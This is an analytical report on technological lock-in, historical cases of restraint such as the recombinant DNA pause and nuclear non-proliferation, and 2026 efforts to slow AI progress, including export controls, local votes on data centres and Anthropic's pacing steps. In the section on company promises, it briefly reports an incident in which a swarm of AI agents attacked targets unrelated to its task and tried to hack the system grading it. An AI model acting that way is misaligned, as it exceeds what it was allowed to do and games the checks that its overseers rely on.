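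Liebowitz and Margolis would also want to know the cost of changing the law, which Scott didn't estimate. In their view, an inferior technology is a market failure only if somebody could have replaced it for less than the gain. This is a sensible test for a government deciding whether to intervene. To pass it, a critic needs an alternative that has done well in a fair trial, an estimate of the full cost of switching, and an explanation of why those who would gain haven't already paid for the change. A forecaster needs less evidence, because a technology can be very hard to dislodge without being worse than its rivals.

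### Collingridge's dilemma

Power companies learned what reactors cost only after ordering most of them. In 1980 David Collingridge described the general problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, a 2025 position paper that applies this dilemma to AI, stresses that Collingridge didn't think it insurmountable. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that legal institutions are structurally slower than technology, and that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

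Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are cheap to correct. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list his warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle. A society can also keep several options open, though it then gives up some economies of scale.

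He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners feared shortages more than waste, so they forecast demand generously and built power stations to match. Consumers then used more because supply was plentiful, which seemed to confirm the forecast. An AI company could enter the same circle if it fears running out of compute more than it fears idle chips.

### Six indicators

An analyst can turn these cases into questions to ask about any technology:

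- Sunk capital: how much have owners spent on equipment that has no other use, and how long will it last?
- Suppliers: how many firms make the essential parts, and how long would a new one take to start?
- Trained people: would their skills still be worth something if the technology changed?
- Users: can one person switch without waiting for everybody else?
- Law: do contracts, standards or regulations assume the present technology?
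- Alternatives: does one work now, or would somebody have to spend years developing it?

A large past investment does little by itself to show that a technology is locked in, because the owner can't recover money already spent. The useful comparison is between the cost of running the old equipment and the full cost of buying and running something new. If an old plant produces power for 6 cents a unit and a new one would cost 8 cents including construction, the owner will keep the old plant until it wears out.

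Even then, the technology may outlast the equipment. None of the track or rolling stock from the first modern railways is still in use, but over half of the world's railways have the gauge that George Stephenson brought from a coal tramway. Railways almost never replace everything at once, so each new piece has to fit the old ones.

### Applying the indicators to AI

The table gives a judgment for each of five parts of AI in late 2026.

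| Part of AI | What holds it in place | What could change it | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued progress at all | Trained people and published methods in many countries, users, existing chips | A joint decision by the governments that host the large data centres | Strong |
| Speed of progress | Leases, orders and debt | Lenders, shareholders, limits on compute | Weak beyond the next year or two |
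| Dominant model design | Expertise, software, lack of a proven alternative | A design that performs better | Moderate |
| Chip supply chain | Factories, specialised machines, very few suppliers | Years of investment in new factories | Strong |
| Structure of competing firms | Cost of data centres, long contracts | Customers who switch, competition law | Strong for who can compete, weak for who leads |

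**Continued progress.** Stopping progress in AI altogether would be very hard, mainly because so many people know how to improve it. If nobody bought another chip, researchers could still improve software on the chips they have, though each doubling took longer than the last in the earlier calculation with r below 1. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and would object to losing them, but they could keep today's models without getting better ones, so users lock in the existing technology more firmly than its improvement.

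**Model design.** Nearly all leading language models are versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Like Arthur's late buyer, a lab considering an alternative has to compare an untried idea with one that thousands of people have spent nine years improving. But labs have an advantage over that buyer because they train new models every few months and can test another design on a small scale using the same chips. Their customers mostly send and receive text, so many of them would hardly notice the change. A better-performing design could therefore spread quickly, but one that was safer and somewhat less capable would spread much less easily unless customers or regulators offset that disadvantage.

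**Chips.** The supply chain shows all of Collingridge's warning signs. An advanced chip factory takes years to build and costs tens of billions of dollars. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. Buyers have more choice among chip designers. Ehsan (2026), in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans*, reports that Amazon's chip business had reached $20 billion a year in revenue by the spring. But Amazon also relies on TSMC, so its entry doesn't add a manufacturer.

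Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, offers a way to measure this. Each resource that AI depends on gets a score from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), which allows for switching costs and contracts as well as the number of sellers. The analyst then weights the scores by use:

contestability = 1 − sum of (share of use × closure score).

Suppose 70% of AI work runs on chips from a designer with a score of 0.8, and the rest on chips from designers with a score of 0.3. Contestability is 1 − (0.56 + 0.09) = 0.35. If all those chips come from one manufacturer with a score of 0.9, contestability in manufacturing is 0.1. The scores are partly guesswork, but the exercise stops an analyst from mistaking a long list of sellers for a real choice. Bellanca warns that it can still overstate openness, because closed systems tend to attract more use as they become harder to leave.

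**Competing firms.** Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the lifetime capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $2 trillion. Not all of it went on AI, but a newcomer can't match it and will probably have to rent computing power from one of these firms. Contracts also tie customers in. Ehsan reports that Google's cloud business had a backlog of more than $460 billion in the spring. The ranking of the leading AI labs is much less settled, since a person can change chatbots in a minute and a company can often change models within weeks or months. But competition between the labs doesn't guarantee variety. Collingridge thought that rivals can become so committed to one picture of the future that they compete only to reach it first.

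### Half the chips are less than nine months old

The speed of progress needs a separate test because AI grows much faster than the power grids that gave Hughes his idea of momentum. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If so, the total ever sold doubles at the same rate, and about half of it is less than nine months old. A grid whose capacity grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double. It would still have 98% of its planned capacity if its owners cancelled all of next year's construction, whereas the world would have only about half of its planned AI compute if chipmakers sold nothing for nine months.

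A much milder change would also matter. At the present growth rate, all the AI compute ever sold equals about 13 months of sales at today's level. If sales stopped growing but didn't fall, the total after three years would be (13 + 36) / 13 ≈ 4 times what it is now, compared with 16 times if the doubling continued. (Chips get cheaper for the computing power they offer, so a constant budget would give a figure somewhere in between.)

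The level of compute is much harder to reverse. Once a company has paid for its chips, it has a financial reason to keep running them as long as they earn more than the cost of electricity and staff. A government could slow growth just by restricting new purchases, but to reduce AI compute below today's level it would have to make owners switch off working machines. It would also need to act early, because if a harm takes 18 months to become obvious, three quarters of the world's AI compute will by then be newer than the system that caused the harm.

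Replacing chips every few years doesn't make the supply chain more flexible. New chips have to work with existing software, cooling and power supplies, just as new trains have to fit the existing track gauge, so buyers may still depend on the same suppliers.

### Spending that companies have already promised

A sceptic can object that new spending isn't really a new decision, because companies have committed themselves years ahead. The sums are large. Fitzgerald reports that the four biggest American spenders invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on the year before, and expect to invest $720–740 billion in all of 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce that spending by nine American and Chinese companies will rise from $957 billion in 2026 to over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

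Much of this depends on promises to pay. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, reports that debt issued for the American build-out had passed $680 billion by October, and that the Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion in further leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt on company balance sheets. The Bank of England puts the big cloud companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). A company that has signed a lease on a data centre will want to fill it with chips.

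These commitments make a sudden stop in the next year or so unlikely, but they do less to guarantee continued growth. If the $3 trillion falls due evenly over 15 years, that is $200 billion a year, a little over a quarter of what the four companies are spending now. To keep spending rising, they have to sign new and larger contracts every year. They must repay the money they have already borrowed and spent, but that debt doesn't oblige them to buy more chips.

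Borrowing also gives lenders influence. In the third quarter Amazon generated $42.4 billion in cash from its business and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a gap of about $35 billion. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, argues that credit may determine the pace of AI. He manages corporate bond investments at Invesco, so he has a reason to emphasize credit, but the size of Amazon's gap supports his argument. Microsoft expects $170 billion of capital spending in 2026, and Ehsan puts its AI revenue in the spring at an annual rate of about $37 billion.

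Pressure from shareholders doesn't always commit companies to more AI spending. Investors who paid for rapid growth may punish an executive who cuts back, but in July 2026 shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 7% after it announced a record quarterly profit and raised its spending forecast by $15 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Around the same time, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that such spending plans could threaten the companies' credit quality. Alphabet kept its higher forecast in October, so investors' displeasure hasn't yet changed its plans.

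National strategy is the strongest part of the objection and the hardest to measure. Because of the Cold War, the light-water reactor went ahead when an ordinary buyer would have waited for better figures. A government that sees AI as vital to its security could likewise guarantee loans or buy computing power if private investors withdrew. The $720 billion bill would equal most of what the United States spent on defence in 2024. Governments also don't control everything that a build-out needs, and some American towns have voted against having any data centres.

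Lenders may be counting on a slowdown. CFi.CN's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives a forecast in which the big cloud companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, reaches a low of minus $200 billion in 2027. It then recovers because their earnings keep growing by 30% a year and capital spending slows.

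## Learning from technologies that were slowed, redirected or dropped

Lenders can unintentionally slow a technology by demanding repayment. People have also slowed technologies on purpose, and analysts can use those cases to judge whether anyone could do the same with AI. The cases are easy to misuse because a "ban" can mean a few months' delay in some laboratories or a continent's refusal to plant a crop.

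For each case, the analyst should record what people limited (the technology's development, its use or its spread to new owners), how far the technology had got, who held back, for how long, and what they sacrificed by doing so. The sacrifice is the easiest of these to forget, but it matters a great deal for AI, because people find it easy to give up a technology they never much wanted.

In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve moratoria and sorted them by purpose. Some allow time to study a danger and can be lifted once the danger is understood. Others express a belief that an activity is wrong, which safety studies can't settle. The rest help negotiations by preventing either side from gaining an advantage during the talks. A moratorium's purpose gives some indication of how long it will last, though many have more than one.

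### Biologists pause their own experiments

In 1972 biologists published the first successful experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. Some of their colleagues feared that an altered microbe might escape. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. According to Herzog and Parson, all researchers complied, including those who thought the danger exaggerated. In February 1975, scientists met officials, lawyers and journalists at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Most private biotechnology firms later followed the government's version of these rules, partly to avoid stricter rules that Congress was considering. Within a few years the risks proved smaller than biologists had feared.

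The pause delayed some of each laboratory's experiments by about seven months. It also came before anyone had invested much, when Collingridge thought change was easy.

A later pause went less well. The researchers kept to it, but they didn't convince outsiders that they were the right people to judge the risk. By 2011 two teams had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. They extended it, then ended it a year later, before most countries had adopted specific safety rules. One critic complained that many of the researchers had spent the time justifying themselves. After safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government suspended funding for such experiments in October 2014.

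### An airliner that Congress stopped paying for

In 1963, President Kennedy launched a program to build an American supersonic airliner, with the government paying most of the cost. Congress ended the funding in 1971. In a social media thread arguing that AI is not inevitable, Thierry (2026) cites this decision against the claim that there is too much money in AI for anyone to stop it. The United States also banned supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and is only now relaxing the ban for quieter jets.

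We know roughly what the Americans gave up, because Britain and France went ahead with Concorde. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only 14 of the planes. Concorde burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a jumbo jet carrying several times as many passengers. It might have done better without the American ban, which closed off many possible routes, and the steep rise in oil prices at the end of 1973. Still, Congress stopped a project that depended on public money and faced uncertain demand, so the case is weak evidence about a technology that private investors are eager to fund.

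### No cloned children

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in Scotland in 1996. Ten days after her creators announced her birth in early 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private researchers to hold off too. The biotechnology industry's association agreed at once but warned him against hasty laws. Congress never passed a ban, because drug companies and scientists feared that a broad one would also stop valuable work on cells. Many other countries and several American states did pass bans, and Thierry notes that there is still no credible report of a cloned human.

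People have held back from using cloning to have children, but the technique has kept improving. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, and companies now sell cloned pets. Cloning was also very unreliable, with Dolly the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Few parents wanted a cloned child, and most infertile couples had other options, such as IVF. Lack of demand may explain this restraint as much as the law does.

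Herzog and Parson think a ban on a fast-moving technology is hard to draft, because a broad one blocks useful research and a narrow one stops working when scientists find methods it doesn't cover.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

Kennedy warned early on that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963, he said he could see 15, 20 or 25 nations having the weapons in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). Nine nations have them today, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

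The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that a similar one wouldn't restrain AI. India, Pakistan and North Korea did all build weapons after 1968, and nine countries now have them. But whether the treaty failed depends on how many countries would have them without it.

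Kennedy's forecasts are a poor guide to that number. His first deadline passed with only five nuclear powers, four years before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't explain the shortfall. The programmes that governments abandoned are better evidence. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports that governments undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten countries have built their own bombs, including South Africa, which later dismantled them, so roughly 21 to 28 programmes stopped before producing a bomb. Some of those governments gave in to pressure, some relied on American protection, and some found the work too hard or too expensive.

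An earlier attempt to control the technology itself, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, had failed. It proposed international control of atomic energy, but the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that one researcher, Boudreaux, draws the lesson for AI that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. The 1968 treaty is a partial counterexample, showing that an unequal agreement can last if the weaker side gets something it wants. It favoured the countries that already had bombs, but nearly every other country eventually joined, in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise of disarmament.

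Restraint on nuclear weapons may not last. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. *Nuclear Progress Amidst Gloomy Political Outlook* (Deen, 2026) reports that most of the nine nuclear-armed states are upgrading their weapons and that North Korea plans to build more. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds that countries remained divided over disarmament and the spread of weapons after that year's conference on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

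### One crop, two continents

American farmers plant mostly genetically modified varieties of several major crops. Herzog and Parson report that European officials approved only two modified crops in eight years under rules adopted in 1990. In 1999 twelve EU member states, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend new approvals until the rules were stricter. Approvals resumed in 2004, but a decade later nine countries still blocked cultivation.

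As with electricity in London and Chicago, scientific knowledge can't explain the difference. Europe's Green parties had political influence, and the mad cow crisis had destroyed much of the public's trust in the food industry. Several scientific reviews found that genetically modified crops were about as safe as conventional ones, so Europeans continued to hold back on them without much support from experts.

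Europeans also gave up less than it seems by restricting genetically modified crops. Their farmers could keep using conventional seed, and they fed their animals on imported soya, much of it genetically modified. The restrictions limited where the crops were grown, but had less effect on how much was grown worldwide. Seed companies could keep developing new varieties because they had customers in the Americas.

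### A programme that grew under a ban

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union joined the United States and many other countries in signing a convention that banned developing, producing and stockpiling them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes with tens of thousands of staff. While Western biologists were debating the safety of recombinant DNA, Soviet military planners wanted to use it to make germs more dangerous.

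In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

The United States gave up germ warfare while the Soviet Union expanded it, although both had nuclear weapons to fall back on. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to America in 1992, said he had long assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If his colleagues assumed the same, the lack of inspections not only let the Soviets cheat but also let them go on believing that they had to.

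### Comparing the six

The entries below are rough judgments about conditions when people decided whether to hold back.

| Case and what people limited | Demand | Capable actors | Verification | Sunk capital | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75: some experiments | Strong among scientists | Few laboratories | Hard, but scientists wanted to publish | Low | Other experiments while they waited | Held for seven months |
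| US supersonic airliner, 1971: development | Doubtful | Three teams of countries | Easy | Moderate | Ordinary jets | Stopped in America only |
| Human cloning, from 1997: one use | Weak | Few at first, more later | Fairly hard | Low | IVF, donors, adoption | No credible birth so far |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1968: spread | Strong for some states | Dozens of states | Possible with inspections | High where a programme was advanced | An ally's protection | Nine nuclear powers |
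| Modified crops in Europe, from 1999: cultivation | Moderate | A few large seed companies | Easy, by testing plants | Low in Europe | Ordinary seed, imported feed | Little cultivation |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972: development and possession | Strong in the military | Several states | Very hard | High | Nuclear weapons | Programme grew in secret |

In all five cases where people held back, demand was weak, there was a tolerable substitute, or the wait was short. The Soviet Union also had a substitute but did not hold back, so meeting at least one of these conditions may be necessary for restraint but isn't enough.

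In all six cases, research also continued somewhere. Biologists resumed their experiments, Europeans built Concorde, and the nuclear powers went on designing bombs. This seems to suggest that people can limit the use or spread of a technology more easily than its development. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a wider set of cases. He argues that innovation is easier to prevent than its spread, because most of an industry's new ideas come from one or a few cities, whereas other countries can easily copy a technology that already exists. He points out that countries building nuclear power stations today still use reactor types developed before 1970, which suggests that American regulation slowed research well beyond America.

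The two conclusions partly concern different kinds of technology. Bombs need large plants and rare materials, so they spread slowly even after their design was known. Software needs neither, so Heninger's order is probably right for AI.

The evidence that verification matters comes mostly from the Soviet case. The DNA pause was also hard to check, but it held, though only for seven months and among scientists who wanted to publish their results. The table also makes verification look more fixed than it is. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and that most crises over the technology's spread were disputes about where that line was. Inspectors could check for violations only after governments had agreed on what counted as a violation.

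South Africa is the only country to have given up a complete nuclear arsenal that it built itself, so this example deserves little weight. Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of five features. Even if each feature were rated only high or low, there would be 32 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them.

### Forgotten projects and unprofitable ones

Maas warns that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but largely forget projects that were never built. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need much more investigation. If most such projects left no public record, restraint is more common than we think.

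The opposite error is to count every abandoned project as an example of restraint. Maas's essay includes the American Strategic Computing Initiative, but that programme had failed to meet its own goals. The essay also attributes the early electric car's decline to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. But batteries of the time were heavy and held little energy, which alone would have put off drivers who wanted to go touring. Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, but argues that in a few cases people acted because of risk, treaties or public pressure.

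A made-up example shows how far the two errors can mislead. Suppose inventors propose 100 technologies, of which 40 would be profitable and 60 wouldn't. People build 30 of the profitable ones and none of the unprofitable ones. They choose not to build the other 10 profitable ones, so the true rate of restraint is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If historians remember everything that people built but only a fifth of what they didn't, their records contain 30 technologies that were built, 2 cases of restraint and 12 unprofitable ideas.

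- A historian who counts only the true cases of restraint gets 2 out of 32, or 6%.
- One who counts every unbuilt technology as restraint gets 14 out of 44, or 32%.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to avoid the second error with a strict definition. It looks for cases where someone might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on them. By that standard, the supersonic airliner is a doubtful case, and human cloning may be too.

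Heninger has investigated three cases for the project. One is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year and, by mid-century, benefit the world by $1–10 trillion a year, including at least tens of billions for each large country. Opposition from most climate scientists and some environmental groups has held back even small experiments. But most of the benefits are decades away, so governments haven't yet been strongly tempted to use the technology.

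The others are nuclear power and vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes the caution about these trials partly to regulators, who are blamed if they approve something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. It argues that limits on building nuclear plants also slowed improvement in the technology, because engineers had fewer plants to learn from. This is consistent with Wright's law, and it suggests that a government can slow a technology's development by restricting its use.

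All three technologies have very large benefits, but AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its comparison is how much of the money anyone could have kept. A power company can't charge for the cleaner air its reactor provides. This is much less of a problem for AI companies, which charge their users directly. When AI Impacts made its comparison, it put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. Four American companies alone now expect to invest over seven times that in 2026, so some very large firms clearly believe they can capture the value.

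### How the cases would have to differ

The DNA pause would tell us more about AI if rival companies had already borrowed billions to splice genes, and if scientists had agreed to stop for years with no date for resuming. The airliner would be a closer match if private investors had been funding it and many passengers had wanted to fly on it. Cloning would be closer if military leaders had expected it to help rivals win wars. The European crop case would be closer if the crops had endangered people who refused to plant them, since a country that bans advanced AI may still be harmed by a system built abroad.

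Nuclear weapons come closest to AI in strategic importance, but a stockpiled bomb earns no money. Maas observes that people have found it easier to drop technologies that took a long time to build and made no money along the way. AI systems make money at every stage and reach people faster than most machines. *AI is already here* (Pinero De Plaza, 2026) cites a study of 130 technologies across 228 countries, in which newer, smaller and simpler ones generally spread faster. It argues that people usually bring a technology into daily life because it is convenient, before the public has agreed on any terms for its use.

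The Soviet case is more relevant once a developer has finished training its model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, so at that stage AI is easier to inspect than a germ laboratory. But a finished model can run on a few chips and fits into about a terabyte of storage, so a government that deleted one could hardly prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy.

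Even the first stage may become harder to see as software becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that efficiency improves 3-fold to 60-fold each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips would then need only 1,000 after about four years at the slowest rate, or about one year at the fastest. Uranium enrichment has also become easier, but never nearly as fast.

Partial success might also help less with AI. AI Impacts observes that for somebody worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so halving the number halves the problem. But a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case a treaty that left the world with nine of them instead of twenty-five would have failed.

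## Checking whether attempts to set the pace of AI have worked

In autumn 2026, governments, voters and AI companies all tried to influence the course of AI, or promised to. Such an attempt has worked if the speed or direction of AI capability differs measurably from what would have happened without it. A signature alone doesn't meet that standard, nor does a delay that a lab would have needed anyway.

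Comparing the actual pace of AI with what it would have been without intervention matters because AI has been speeding up. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing. Ball said that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate." Suppose a capability score rose by 10 points last year and would rise by 30 this year without restraint, but rises by 20 because labs hold back. A graph would show the annual gain doubling, even though restraint had made it a third smaller than it would have been.

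Advocates of pacing AI can always excuse fast progress by saying it would otherwise have been even faster. To rule out that excuse, they can publish in advance the path they expect progress to take. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, which assume no deliberate slowdown, could serve as a baseline.

Slowing AI progress is a means to safety. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats restraint as one of three "security factors", alongside safety progress and risk evaluation. If a lab slows down for a year but learns nothing in that time, it gains little beyond the slower pace.

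### Chip export controls

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. American rules already barred the sale of the best chips to China, but Chinese labs could rent them abroad.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The figure comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cut-off, which a licensing rule may not achieve. A release schedule is also an imperfect measure of progress, because a lab that releases half as often but improves its models twice as much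 each time hasn't slowed down.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule it would release its next major model in January 2027. An on-time release will be weak evidence about the new rule's effect, since Moonshot may have done much of the training before November. A delay until July 2027 would be better evidence, especially if Chinese labs that never relied on overseas chips kept to their own schedules.

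Some restricted chips seem to have got past earlier controls. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. If he is right, the controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot, but they may still have delayed K3 by making the chips harder to get.

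Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. Ahmed says the labs are under pressure from export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation, so if the gap widens, we can't tell from that alone which of them caused it.

The capability gap between labs can also change while the lag in months stays the same. If time horizons double every seven months, a lab six months behind has about 55% of the leader's horizon. If they double every 129 days, it has about 37%. Analysts should therefore report both the lag and the capability gap. Even if export controls succeeded completely against Chinese labs, they would do little to slow the world's best AI, which American companies build. Export controls mainly affect who controls advanced AI, and affect when it arrives only indirectly.

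### Votes against data centres

On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire, and Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so many of them probably weren't trying to slow AI. Their votes could still slow it if they reduce total compute.

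That depends on what developers do next. With AI computing capacity doubling every nine months, losing 10% of the world's total would set growth back by

9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 1.4 months.

If developers rebuilt four-fifths of the lost capacity elsewhere, the remaining 2% loss would set growth back about eight days. Developers also propose more sites than they expect to use, so a vote may block a data centre that nobody would have built. To measure the effect, an analyst would have to find out whether each blocked project's chips went somewhere else.

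At the national level, by contrast, President Trump backed more data centres in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is what Amodei called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it.

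He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said pacing doesn't mean halting training. As a yardstick, he suggested that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).

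*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Public endorsements could help in a race where each lab would hold back if it expected the others to. But nobody has yet defined the slowdown, so a company gives up nothing by endorsing it.

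On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
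- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four limits compute, training runs or the rate of progress. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The same day, OpenAI announced a large set of products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

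Better auditing might still prevent accidents. It could also help outsiders check a later agreement on pace if auditors reported when training runs began and how labs divided their compute. Under the accord, auditors assess only whether the controls work.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei announced more concrete steps on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

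Six weeks is a long delay for one company, but it is only about a ninth of the shortest delay that Amodei said would make a great difference. A rival four weeks behind can take the lead before the delay ends. Anthropic can also use the idle chips for experiments and start in January with better methods, so its own progress may slow by less than six weeks. Outsiders would struggle to detect even the full delay. Time horizons double every 129 days, so they grow by about 25% in six weeks, and a single model can easily be further than that above or below the trend.

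Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. These moves change the staffing of research and would take some effort to reverse.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. This delays customers more than it delays research, because the company's own staff can keep using the models. It could slow rivals a little, since they can't distil the models without access to them.

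Anthropic's other step concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Whether to curb this is the biggest question in the pacing debate, according to the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), which presents the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's price is weak evidence of what investors will tolerate.

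A rough calculation shows how much difference the length makes. If a new model makes researchers s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of d days costs them

d × (1 − 1/s) days.

In METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script, s was about 1.8. At that value, a 14-day wait delays progress by about 6 days, a 60-day wait by about 27 and a 90-day wait by 40. If each generation of models would otherwise take six months, these delays lengthen that time by about 3%, 15% and 22%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the pilot covered one task and researchers also have to wait for experiments.

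The rule would matter more if progress began to accelerate sharply. When r is above 1 in the earlier equation, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress becomes infinite within a finite time. A fixed wait prevents this because research over the next two weeks has to rely on models that already exist, though progress could still be extremely fast. The rule also requires someone to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, since Anthropic's staff may use a new model for safety work immediately.

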